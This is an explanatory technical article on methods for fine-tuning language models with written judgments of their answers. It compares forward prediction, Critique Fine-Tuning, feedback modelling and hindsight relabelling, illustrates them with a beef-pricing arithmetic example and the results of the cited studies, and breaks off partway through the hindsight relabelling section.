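# Training language models on natural-language judgments: the main families of methods and how they differ

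## What a judgment contains and where it can enter training

Training on natural-language judgments means improving a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with written assessments of its answers. A person, another model or a piece of software examines an answer and writes a few words on what is good, what is wrong and perhaps how to fix it. Most of the training that shapes how chatbots behave uses only a score for each answer or a record of which of two answers somebody preferred. Methods that use the written assessments differ mainly in where the text enters training.

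### The standard machinery

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It writes an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole answer y to an instruction x is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Seen this way the model is a probability distribution over answers, which researchers in reinforcement learning call a policy and write as π.

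Maximum-likelihood fine-tuning takes a finished answer and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that each token of the answer becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Training minimises the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and one with probability 0.05 adds about 3.0, so training pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Whoever chose the answer has already judged its quality, and the procedure does not check it.

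Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds human judgments of answer quality to training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second network that gives an answer a single number (a scalar reward). Finally, they sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model and make the high-scoring ones more probable. Lambert now treats RLHF as one part of a longer "post-training" process, alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer, as it can in mathematics or code.

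The last step of RLHF needs a brake, since a model under pressure to score well can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual brake is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ p(i) log [p(i) / q(i)]

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they agree everywhere. Otherwise, its value can depend on which distribution comes first. If p gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and q gives each 0.5, KL(p ‖ q) is 0.37 while KL(q ‖ p) is 0.51. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, combined the reward model's score with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model.

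Two other algorithms are often used for comparison. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same instruction, scores them and compares each score with the group's mean. If one answer in four is right and the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, so the right answer gets +0.75 and becomes more probable, while the others get −0.25 and become less probable. Many versions also divide these differences by the spread of the scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model. It trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to favour the preferred answer more strongly than the reference model does. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as much easier to implement and tune than RLHF, and as a standard alternative for models whose weights are public.

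### The triplet, and a question about beef

The basic unit of data for learning from judgments is a triplet (x, y, j) of an instruction, an answer to it and a judgment of that answer. The notation comes from *Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic comparison of ways to train on such data. One of the paper's examples is simple enough to illustrate every method.

- Instruction x: James buys 5 packs of beef that weigh 4 pounds each, at $5.50 per pound. How much did he pay?
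- Answer y: 5 × 5.50 = $27.50.
- Judgment j: the answer "forgets to multiply the total amount of pounds" of beef, 5 × 4.

The model applied the price to each pack instead of each pound. James bought 20 pounds and paid $110. The judgment in this example identifies the mistake and gives a hint about how to fix it, but it does not contain the right answer. Some of the methods described later need the model to work out the rest itself.

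Judgments take many other forms. A programming environment may report that line 73 divided by zero and give the input that caused the failure. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) trains on reports of this sort. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a stronger model writes detailed reasoning about the merits of a short story before scoring it, and all of that reasoning counts as the feedback. A judgment can also be pure praise, a mixture of praise and criticism, or as vague as a user's "I'm not sure, maybe try again?"

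Xu and colleagues argue in the first version of their paper that written judgments are no harder to collect than scores, since annotators who give a score usually have reasons for it and need only write them down. That seems right for the beef question but less so for a short story, where a reader may know which of two drafts is better well before they can explain why. Even a clear reason takes longer to type than a number.

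### What a score leaves out

The usual argument for keeping the words of a judgment is that turning them into a number loses information. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one judge calls a response "redundant but correct", another calls a different response "compact" with "many typos", and both judgments may become a reward of 0.8. The first response needs cutting and the second needs proofreading, but a training procedure that receives 0.8 for both can't distinguish the two problems.

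The beef question has the same problem in a harsher form. Right-or-wrong scoring gives a zero to the answer $27.50, to an answer that correctly finds 20 pounds but then multiplies wrongly to get $100, and to a refusal to answer. GRPO makes this a little worse. Hübotter and colleagues point out that it applies the same number to every token of an answer, so it penalizes the harmless opening words as much as the faulty sum. If all the sampled answers are wrong, every score equals the group mean and the model learns nothing from the batch.

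Some researchers have quantified the loss. *STRIDE* (2026) notes that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, and that a vast number of lines of reasoning receive the same reward. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) compares a score from 1 to 10, which carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, with 1,024 tokens of text from a vocabulary of 150,000, which could carry up to about 17,600 bits.

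The second figure is a very generous upper bound, because nearly all of the 17,600 bits encode choices of wording. For example, "You priced the packs" and "the weight is missing from your sum" share almost no tokens but lead to the same correction. A judgment's value for training depends on how much the text reveals about the answer and how much of that the training method can use. The information argument establishes neither. It shows that a score cannot distinguish between certain faults, but leaves open whether a model trained on the words ends up better.

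Luo and colleagues add two objections to scores that have less to do with how much information they carry. Mixed or uncertain comments have no obvious place on a scale, so converting them to scores is somewhat arbitrary. Praise is also much easier to earn on a simple sum than on a hard programming problem, so a model trained on both at once receives lopsided rewards. Scores are still convenient, because an optimiser can compare, average and maximise them, and there is no equally obvious way to optimise for a written comment.

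A full demonstration, such as a worked solution ending in $110, would tell the model more than the judgment does, but someone has to produce it. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe written feedback as richer than a score and easier to produce than a demonstration, which is probably the most sensible statement of its appeal.

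### Two ways to factor a triplet

Once the triplets exist, what should the model learn to predict? The rules of probability supply much of the answer. Given an instruction x, the chance of seeing a particular answer together with a particular judgment can be split in either of two orders:

p(y, j | x) = p(y | x) × p(j | x, y) = p(j | x) × p(y | x, j)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model answers $27.50 half the time and that the judge complains about the missing weight in 90% of those cases. The answer and the complaint then occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The same probability can be calculated starting from the complaint. If the complaint also follows some other wrong answers and appears in 60% of all cases, then $27.50 must be the answer in 75% of the cases with the complaint, since 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Both products describe the same data, but the first uses the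 probability of the complaint given the answer and the second uses the probability of the answer given the complaint. A language model can learn either conditional distribution.

In the first product, p(y | x) is the probability of the answer given the instruction, and fitting it to the triplet's answer is ordinary fine-tuning. The other factor, p(j | x, y), is the probability of the judgment given the instruction and the answer. Training on this factor is forward prediction, in which the model receives the question and "$27.50" and learns to produce the complaint about the weight. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this to agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. The method leaves the agent's mistaken step in the context and trains the agent on an expert model's critique of it, followed by a corrected step.

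One factor of the second product, p(j | x), is the probability of a judgment given only the question. The methods here rarely use it. The other factor, p(y | x, j), is the basis of hindsight relabelling, which gives the model the question and the complaint and trains it to output "$27.50", even though that answer is wrong. The aim is for the model to learn which answers go with which judgments, so that a user can later replace the complaint with praise to get a good answer.

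Luo and colleagues compare three training methods to ways a robot can learn. Ordinary fine-tuning is like copying a skilled operator's movements. Forward prediction is like predicting what a movement will lead to ("forward dynamics"), and hindsight relabelling is like working out which movement led to a given result ("inverse dynamics").

Another approach falls outside both products because it uses a text that is not in the triplet. The model, or occasionally someone else, rewrites the answer using the judgment. The model is then trained on p(y′ | x), so it learns to produce the rewritten answer y′ (a refinement) from the instruction alone. This could fairly be called pseudo-improvement, because y′ is not guaranteed to be better than the original answer. For example, a model that reads the complaint about the weight may write $110, or it may stop after multiplying 5 by 4.

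The two remaining methods use p(y | x, j) to construct a training signal. Even a model that has never trained on judgments shifts its probabilities when one appears in its prompt, and the shift differs from token to token. Xu and colleagues compare the probability of each answer token under the real complaint and under invented praise. They treat the tokens that the complaint makes much more probable as faulty, and lower their probability by unlikelihood training. Hübotter and colleagues use self-distillation, in which the model with the judgment in its prompt is the teacher. They train the same model, without the judgment in its prompt, to match the teacher's token probabilities, using a KL divergence to measure the mismatch.

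| Method | What the model has in front of it | What it trains on | In the beef example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | x and y | j | writes the complaint about "$27.50" |
| Hindsight relabelling | x and j | y | writes "$27.50" when the complaint is in the prompt |
| Pseudo-improvement | x | y′ | writes the revised answer, right or wrong |
| Unlikelihood training | x | y, with suspect tokens pushed down | becomes less likely to write "5 × 5.50" |
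| Self-distillation | x | the self-teacher's token probabilities | moves towards the choices it would make after reading the complaint |

Actual systems mix these. For instance, the corrected step in Zeng and colleagues' data is a kind of refinement, so their agents learn from both the judgment and a better answer.

### Feedback that changes the model, and feedback that does not

All five methods change the model's weights. A simpler method is to paste the complaint into the conversation and ask for another attempt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Many systems work this way, and it often helps. But if a new user asks about James's beef, the model starts from the same weights and is as likely as before to say $27.50. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the two uses of feedback by persistence: feedback at run time improves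 a single episode, unless the system stores it in some kind of memory, while feedback in training affects every later conversation. Run-time revision also takes extra computation because the model has to answer each question more than once.

Training methods differ in where the triplets come from. Offline training uses a fixed set, which may contain other models' answers. Online training collects new judgments on the current model's own answers as training proceeds. If a model has stopped pricing packs but now makes multiplication errors, it gains little from a stored judgment about packs, whereas a judge who sees the new answer can point out the new error. Online training therefore needs a judge to be available throughout. Luo and colleagues combine the two, with an offline stage followed by rounds of new feedback. Results also depend on whether training starts from a base model with no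 training in following instructions (a cold start) or a model that already has such training (a warm start).

### The test they share

A model can get very good at using feedback without getting any better at answering. Song and colleagues therefore separate two goals. One is total reward over a conversation in which the model answers, receives a judgment and revises. The other is reward on the first answer alone, which they write as

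J(π) = E[R(x, y)], with x drawn from the task's instructions and y from π(· | x)

Here R is the reward for an answer and E the average over instructions and answers. The judgment j is nowhere in the formula. It may shape π during training, but when the test comes the model has only the question. (R, on the other hand, is a score. Even researchers who keep numbers out of training need them to find out whether it worked.)

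When Song and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning on whole conversations, the model's second attempts improved but its first attempts barely did. The model could earn reward by revising well after receiving feedback, so training put little pressure on it to avoid the initial mistake. Their test suits feedback from people, who are seldom available when a user wants an answer. It suits feedback from tools less well, because a deployed programming agent can often run its code and read the error message, as it did in training.

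Hindsight relabelling fits the test a little awkwardly, because the model is trained to answer with a judgment in its prompt. Luo and colleagues handle this by putting a stock line of praise before each test question. That seems fair, because the praise is written before the answer and so cannot reveal anything about pounds or packs.

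## Forward prediction: learning to write the judgment

Forward prediction passes the first-answer test without changing the prompt. The model is trained to write judgments, but at test time it receives only a question and has to answer it. It is not obvious why learning to judge answers should make a model better at giving them.

Xu and colleagues trace forward prediction to work on dialogue systems by Weston (2016) and Li and colleagues (2017), in which a system learned to predict the feedback on its own replies. Chen and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to large language models as "mistake analysis", in which the model learns to write an answer and then assess it.

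### The loss with two terms

Xu and colleagues write the loss, the quantity that training minimises, as

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − (1/Q) Σₜ log p(jₜ | x, y, j₁…jₜ₋₁)

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and Q the number in the judgment. Apart from the division by N and Q, the two terms add up to −log p(y, j | x), so this loss fits both factors of p(y | x) × p(j | x, y) at once.

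On the beef question, the second term trains the model to write the complaint about the weight, as intended. But the first term is ordinary fine-tuning on "5 × 5.50 = $27.50". The complaint comes later in the text, so it doesn't affect this term, which would be the same if the judge had praised the answer.

Averaging the loss separately over the answer and the judgment can make this worse. If a mistaken answer has 10 tokens and the judgment explaining the mistake has 30, each answer token has a weight of 1/10 and each judgment token has a weight of 1/30, so an answer token counts three times as much as a judgment token.

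The damage depends on how well the model already answers questions. A base model that barely answers them may gain something from imitating flawed answers, but a model that already answers well can get much worse. Xu and colleagues found roughly this when they tried the two-term loss as a baseline. It slightly improved a base model and badly degraded a chat model.

An obvious remedy is to delete the first term and keep

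L = −(1/Q) Σₜ log p(jₜ | x, y, j₁…jₜ₋₁)

The wrong answer stays in the context for the model to read, but training no longer teaches the model to write it. Most recent work uses this version.

Deleting the answer term does not resolve two objections. Xu and colleagues point out that the model writes its answer before any judgment, so learning to judge "does not necessarily translate into enhanced response generation". The second objection is that judgments can be wrong or empty. Deleting the term makes this problem worse, because the model then learns to produce only the judgment and has nothing else to learn from when the judgment is bad.

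### Critique Fine-Tuning

The best-known test of the judgment-only loss is *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025), which used 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection that draws on educational and quiz websites. About 65% of it is mathematics, and the rest includes business, physics, chemistry and the humanities. Language models had extracted and tidied the answers, and nobody had checked them.

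GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was the judge. Its prompt described a student trying to solve a question and asked for a brief explanation of whether the answer was correct, followed by a verdict of right or wrong. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers to be right, although the paper elsewhere reports an error rate of over half for this sample.

One of the answers explains what mitosis, or ordinary cell division, does for living things and claims that it produces eggs and sperm. GPT-4o's judgment is positive about most of the answer but includes the correction that eggs and sperm come from a different process, meiosis, and ends with "wrong". Unlike the judgment about the beef, this one supplies the correct fact as well as pointing out the mistake.

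Wang and colleagues trained three base models, each with about 7 billion weights, on these judgments. One pass over the data in batches of 512 takes about 98 updates. For comparison, they ran ordinary fine-tuning on three sets of 50,000 answers: the original answers, answers GPT-4o had marked correct, and answers GPT-4o had written. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

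| What the model learned to write | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers GPT-4o marked correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Answers GPT-4o wrote | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's judgments of the original answers | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

All three models got worse when trained to imitate the unchecked answers and better when trained to judge answers from the same source. The models in the last row had no practice at answering questions during fine-tuning, and at test time they answered directly, without writing a judgment. They still beat models fine-tuned only on answers, which suggests that learning to judge affects how well a model answers.

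The size of the advantage is somewhat uncertain. Wang and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report by its score on MATH-500, a subset of one of the six benchmarks. The 2024 AIME competition, another of the six, has only 30 questions, so a single question changes that score by 3.3 points. Neither issue is likely to explain the 10.4-point gap on Qwen2.5-7B, but the 3.5-point gap on DeepSeek-Math-7B is less certain.

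The advantage also varies with the data. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, learning the judgments beat learning the original answers by 22 points with WebInstruct, 15.8 with MetaMathQA, and only 5.9 with NuminaMath, whose answers were good enough that imitating them already gave 47.3%. Some of the largest gaps are therefore due in large part to the poor quality of the imitated answers. But training on judgments of WebInstruct's answers also gave the best result of the three collections, even though imitating those answers gave the worst. Wang and colleagues credit the practice of spotting errors and elsewhere point to WebInstruct's wider range of topics, but the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

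Several other variations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B help to narrow down what matters:

- Judging the model's own answers, instead of WebInstruct's, gave 55.1% against 57.1%. The source of the answers seems to matter little.
- With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as judge, accuracy was 52.0%. That is slightly more than the model got from imitating answers by the full GPT-4o.
- Judgments of about the same length as ordinary answers gave 55.2%, so the gain doesn't come simply from training on more text.
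- Adding 50,000 good worked answers from another collection, AceMath, lowered accuracy to 54.8% when mixed in and to 51.6% when used as a second stage.

The last result is odd because one would expect a model that had learned to judge to benefit from practice at answering well. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two objectives conflict. Alternatively, the AceMath answers may have been less useful for this model, since training on them alone gave 49.7%.

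Critique Fine-Tuning also takes little computing time for somebody who has access to a stronger model to write the judgments. Wang and colleagues compared their model with SimpleRL, which applies reinforcement learning with checked answers to the same base model. SimpleRL averaged 50.9% on five benchmarks after 1,152 hours of computing time on H100 chips, and Critique Fine-Tuning averaged 50.2% after 8 hours. The 8 hours don't include the time GPT-4o took to write 50,000 judgments, which SimpleRL didn't need.

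These results came from quite unreliable judgments. Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of them by hand and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%. Both GPT-4o and the people checking its judgments made mistakes on one fairly routine problem, finding the roots of 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5. GPT-4o approved the answer (−5 ± i√4191)/86. The paper corrects this to (−25 ± 5i√213)/86, which is also wrong because it keeps an arithmetic slip from the original solution. The correct roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86.

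### How much of the gain is the judge's own knowledge?

These results may show only that the smaller models learned from GPT-4o's reasoning, and that it hardly mattered that the reasoning came in the form of a judgment. GPT-4o was much better at mathematics than the models it was judging, and a detailed judgment contains a good deal of correct mathematics. The comparison with answers that GPT-4o wrote is some evidence against this explanation, since those answers also draw on GPT-4o's knowledge. But the comparison isn't conclusive, because a judgment of a wrong answer shows a tempting wrong method as well as the right one.

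*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because the models judge their own answers instead of relying on a stronger judge. Its method, Self-Critique Fine-Tuning, keeps only the judgments that assess an answer correctly, as checked against the known solution, and trains the model on the words of those judgments alone. The models were "reasoning models", which write a long chain of thought before they answer, and their judgments also included these chains. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on an equal number of their own answers, also filtered against the known solutions.

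The gains were much smaller. Training on judgments raised a 7-billion-weight model's average score over four benchmarks from 58.5% to 61.7%, while training on its own filtered answers raised it to 59.1%. A 14-billion-weight model went from 68.1% to 69.8% with judgments and to 68.6% with its own filtered answers. For two models with 1.5 billion weights, learning from judgments added 0.5 and 0.1 points, which could easily be noise. All these models had already received far more training in mathematics than the base models in the earlier study, so they had less room to improve. The results still suggest that learning to judge has some value of its own, and that a large part of the earlier gain came from having GPT-4o as the teacher.

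### The same method with vague judgments

Luo and colleagues ran Critique Fine-Tuning as a baseline for their own method and got a very different result. Their fine-tuned model averaged 9.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 27.0% for the base model. Its score on MATH-500 fell from 63.8% to 27.0%, and it solved no problems on the 2025 AIME.

The base model was Qwen2.5-7B, the same one that had gained 11.2 points in the original study. The answers are unlikely to be the cause, because Luo and colleagues sampled them from the model itself, and in the original study judgments of a model's own answers had worked nearly as well as judgments of answers from other sources. A careless run is possible but not the most likely explanation, since Wenhu Chen is an author of both papers.

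Luo and colleagues generated the judgments with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and wanted the kind of feedback that is cheap to collect. They prompted the model to write a summary of one to three sentences as a "professional reviewer", describing the answer and its reasoning in general terms. They forbade it to mention where the answer went wrong or how it could be better. A typical judgment calls a solution "correct and clear" and its reasoning concise and effective. For the beef question, such a judge might write that the answer is wrong, brief and poorly reasoned, without mentioning the packs or the pounds.

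A model can learn to predict such judgments by learning to tell right answers from wrong ones, which has some value. But it can also predict most of the words by learning only the style, and those words contain no mathematics. This probably explains why the method stopped helping, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model got so much worse than when it started. One plausible cause is that the model learned to answer mathematical questions with a few sentences of general comment, or at least with much less working. This is a guess, because Luo and colleagues don't break down the failed answers.

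They conclude that Critique Fine-Tuning needs detailed, high-quality judgments. That seems right, although the experiment changed the judge, the questions and the style of the judgments at once. Length alone is a less likely explanation, because shortening the judgments to the length of ordinary answers in the original study lowered the score by only 1.9 points, though even those were far longer than three sentences of adjectives. The safest reading is that forward prediction needs substantive judgments, because the judgment is all the model learns to write.

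### Predicting judgments alongside reinforcement learning

One way to reduce this dependence is to make the judgment an extra source of training instead of the only one. Song and colleagues do this in a method they call feedback modelling, which adds the judgment-only loss to reinforcement learning on their two-attempt conversations. Training combines two objectives:

maximise J(π) − λ × L(π)

Here J is the expected reward over both attempts, L is the judgment-only loss, and λ sets the weight of that loss. Song and colleagues set λ to 0.2 in their experiments.

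Each update has three steps. First, the model samples eight answers to a question, receives a judgment of each and writes eight revised answers. Second, GRPO-style reinforcement learning trains the model on both sets of answers. Third, the model is given each question and answer again in a prompt that asks for a judgment, and fine-tuning raises the probability of what the judge wrote. Because this last step treats the answer as fixed text, it doesn't train the model to produce answers that are easy to judge.

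This differs from Critique Fine-Tuning in two useful ways. The model keeps practising answers and is rewarded according to whether they are right, so it has less chance to forget how to answer. The judgments are also about its current mistakes. The judge, Qwen3-235B, was much larger than the learner, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already followed instructions. For mathematics and logic, the judge was prompted to give concrete, actionable hints in under 200 words, nearly the opposite of what Luo and colleagues requested.

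Models trained with this addition gave better first answers than models trained on rewards alone in every setting Song and colleagues tried, from logic puzzles to story writing. Song and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why the addition should help.

### Why rewards alone can be slow

The first part of the argument is about how rarely a weak model succeeds. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model succeeds with probability ε. Pick any one direction in which the weights could move, and let g measure how strongly a small step in that direction would raise the (log) probability of a sampled answer. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each attempt contributes Z = R × g to the estimate of which way to move. Wrong attempts contribute nothing, because R is 0. The averages of Z and Z² over all attempts are therefore

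E[Z] = ε × E[g | success]

E[Z²] = ε × E[g² | success]

The ratio of signal to noise in a single attempt is

|E[Z]| / √E[Z²] = √ε × |E[g | success]| / √E[g² | success] ≤ √ε

The inequality holds because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The number of attempts needed for a reliable estimate grows with the inverse square of this ratio, so it is at least on the order of 1/ε. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, it takes about a hundred attempts to determine whether to move forwards or backwards in a given direction.

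Before training, the Llama model got about one in a thousand attempts right on one of the puzzles. A training batch had 256 first attempts, so at that rate about three batches in four would contain no correct first attempt. The judge comments on every attempt, so even those batches would come with 256 explanations of what went wrong.

The second part of the argument concerns what the model can learn from its few successes. A network turns each question and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes its output from that list. Song and colleagues examine the directions in which successful answers push the weights that produce this representation. If the successes are much alike, they push in only a few directions. The remaining directions are those where the average squared push from successful answers is below some small number η. At the start of training,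 the reward signal across all of these directions together is at most ε√η, which is 0.002 when ε = 0.01 and η = 0.04. Some of what the model needs to learn may lie in those directions, where rewards would hardly change the weights.

In one of Song and colleagues' puzzles, the model must find the shortest path through a grid, or answer "infeasible" if no path exists. They observed that models trained on rewards alone got stuck answering "infeasible" whatever the grid looked like. Presumably that answer was right often enough to earn some reward, and each reward reinforced it. A judge replied to one of these answers that the move down from the second square was open, then listed the steps to the destination. To predict that text, the model has to keep track of which squares are open.

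The mathematical version of this last point is a theorem about movement. It models the judge's comments as drawn from a set of types, which the model predicts from the same representation that it uses for answering. After T small updates on judgments, the expected squared distance moved in the neglected directions is

ρ²λ² (T × V + T² × D²)

where ρ is the step size, V measures how much the updates vary in those directions, and D is the size of their average there. D is greater than zero if the model's predictions differ from the judge's comments in some systematic way that involves those directions. So judgments can move parts of the representation that rewards barely touch.

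### What the theory assumes

The setting is idealised, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. The calculation covers single answers, not conversations, and assumes that all the attempts come from the starting model, although training changes what the model writes. It replaces the network's output stage with a simple formula, in which an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and holds those weights fixed when analysing the representation. The result for judgments also uses only the gradients at the starting weights, so at best it describes the early stage of training.

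The bigger limitation, which Song and colleagues acknowledge, is that the theorem shows that the weights move, not that the model improves. They assume that V and D are greater than zero in the directions that matter, and given that assumption, the movement is not very surprising. The V term would be there even for judgments picked at random, since random updates also move the weights away from where they started. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish a helpful comment about pounds of beef from noise. The 1/ε argument is stronger, but it shows only that learning without predicting judgments is harder, not impossible. On the puzzle where the model began at one success in a thousand, reinforcement learning on two-attempt conversations eventually reached 95% on first answers without predicting any judgments.

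The theory can be read as a reply to Xu and colleagues, who worry that the model cannot benefit from the judgment because it writes the answer first. But the same weights produce both. To predict "forgets to multiply the total amount of pounds", a model has to represent, while reading the question, that the price is per pound and that each pack weighs four pounds, which is also what it needs to know to reach $110. Learning to judge can therefore improve the answer even though the judgment comes later. In the results so far, whether it does depends heavily on the judgments, with large gains from GPT-4o's detailed comments and a collapse with GPT-5-nano's vague ones.

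### Letting the model use its own judgments

At run time, a model that has learned to write judgments can answer a question, judge its own answer and then answer again. Xu and colleagues' objection no longer applies, because the judgment now comes before the final answer. Unlike the run-time revision described earlier, this needs no outside judge.

Song and colleagues had models judge and revise their own answers for up to five rounds on logic puzzles and MATH-500. Models trained with feedback modelling improved substantially more from their own judgments than models trained on rewards alone. They also tried rewarding a model for judgments that led to better second answers. On mathematics, this reward made little difference by itself, but adding feedback modelling helped a lot. The improvement levelled off after a few rounds in every case. Learning from a better judge seems to have made each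 revision more useful without making extra rounds worthwhile.

The Critique Fine-Tuning model did worse when it judged its own answers. Wang, Yue and Chen tried two procedures. In the first, the model solves, judges and corrects in a single piece of text. In the second, it judges in a separate step and starts again if it finds a mistake, up to eight times. With a little randomness in the sampling, direct answers scored 78.8% on the MATH benchmark, the single-text procedure 77.2% and the separate judging step 77.9%. With no randomness, direct answers scored 80.2%. The only exceptions were on another benchmark, Minerva-Math, where both procedures scored higher than direct answers by half a point or less at the highest level of randomness.

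In one of the failures, the model misjudged its own answers to a question about how many pairings of a bowl and a glass are possible with four of each. In one run it answered 1, reasoning that the colours had to match, and approved that answer. In another it correctly answered 16 but judged its reasoning flawed. Wang and colleagues also found that the model often failed to repair a mistake it had correctly identified, or made a new one while trying.

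The difference between the two studies probably comes from what the models were trained to do. Critique Fine-Tuning trains a model to write judgments of other people's answers, but not to act on them. Song and colleagues' model revised its own answers throughout training and was rewarded when the revisions were right. Writing a good judgment and using one appear to be separate skills, and forward prediction alone trains only the first.

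## Hindsight relabelling: treating the judgment as the instruction the answer fulfilled

Hindsight relabelling puts the judgment before the answer, instead of after it as in forward prediction, and trains the model to write the faulty answer as if the judgment had been the instruction. The idea makes more sense in robotics, where it began, than in language modelling, where training on a wrong answer can sound perverse.

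### A missed shot hits another target

Suppose a hockey player shoots at the net and misses to the right. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) points out that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

Hindsight Experience Replay trains a policy that takes a goal as part of its input. After each attempt, the algorithm stores every step twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal that the attempt did reach, such as the puck's final position. The stored data therefore includes a success even when the attempt missed its original goal.

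A toy problem shows how much hindsight replay can help. The agent starts with a row of bits, flips one bit at a time and gets a penalty at every step until the row matches a random target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that explores at random will almost never reach the target. A standard algorithm solved the problem for up to 13 bits, and adding hindsight replay raised that to 50.

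Hindsight relabelling requires an easy way to identify a goal that the attempt reached, which for a puck is just its position. It also helps that the goals are similar, because a robot that can slide a puck to one spot has learned most of what it needs to slide it to another.

With language, it is harder to say what goal an answer such as "5 × 5.50 = $27.50" reached. One option is to keep the question and add the judgment, which turns the request into "answer this, but forget to multiply by the weight". Another is to rewrite the question so that the answer is right, such as "James buys 5 packs of beef at $5.50 per pack. How much did he pay?" The rewritten question is closer to the hockey example, because somebody might ask it. Hardly anyone wants an answer that forgets the weight, so training on that request is useful only if it also teaches the model something about avoiding the mistake.

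### Rewriting the instruction

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies the rewriting approach to agents that browse websites and call software tools. The pipeline first classifies each failed run and discards those with serious reasoning errors or nothing worth keeping. For the remaining runs, a model lists what the agent achieved, using only facts from the record. GPT-4o-mini then leaves the run unchanged and writes a new instruction that those achievements would satisfy. Finally, Qwen2.5-72B checks the instruction against the run.

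In one example, a user asked which of their open issues on a software project had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, applied a filter that returned 8 with recent updates, and reported that none were stale. The new instruction asks for all the user's open issues, with labels and dates. If 8 of the 11 had recent updates, the other 3 seem to be what the user wanted. A report of "8 open issues" doesn't properly answer the new instruction either, though both models accepted it.

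Ding's human annotators were more positive about the data as a whole, rating 97.1% of a sample of accepted rewrites as valid. The pipeline turned 3,000 failed runs into 2,144 training examples for $2.98. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 web tasks not used to collect the data.

| Training data | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2 |
| Failed runs, unchanged | 13.9 |
| Failed runs, each introduced as a failed attempt | 14.5 |
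| Successful runs only | 17.8 |
| AgentHER, fine-tuning only | 24.0 |
| AgentHER, with an added DPO step | 26.5 |

Introducing each failed run as a failed attempt is a crude way of adding the judgment to the prompt, and it gained only 0.6 points over leaving the failures unmarked. Rewriting the instruction did far better, though AgentHER also filtered out the worst runs. These results don't show how well detailed judgments would work, because one fixed sentence does not describe how one failure differs from another.

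Even attaching random instructions to the runs gave 20.4%, which beats training on successes alone. Some of the gain may come from training on more runs, whatever instructions accompany them. Repeating the process for two more rounds added 1.4 and then 0.3 points, as the agent improved and its failures became harder to relabel.

For training on judgments, a more basic drawback of rewriting is that it discards the assessment of what went wrong after using it to help produce the new instruction. A model can learn from the words of a judgment only if they are added to the prompt.

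### Early versions with simple verdicts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to language models in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, calling their method Hindsight Instruction Relabeling. The model samples answers to a set of questions. A script compares each answer with the known solution and, based on the result, replaces the original instruction with one that the answer fulfils, even if the answer is wrong. The model trains on all the relabelled answers, and the cycle repeats.

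The danger is that the model ignores the new instruction and learns to give the wrong answer whatever the prompt says. Zhang and colleagues add a contrastive loss to prevent this:

L = −Σᵢ log [p(yᵢ | xᵢ) / Σₖ p(yᵢ | xₖ)]

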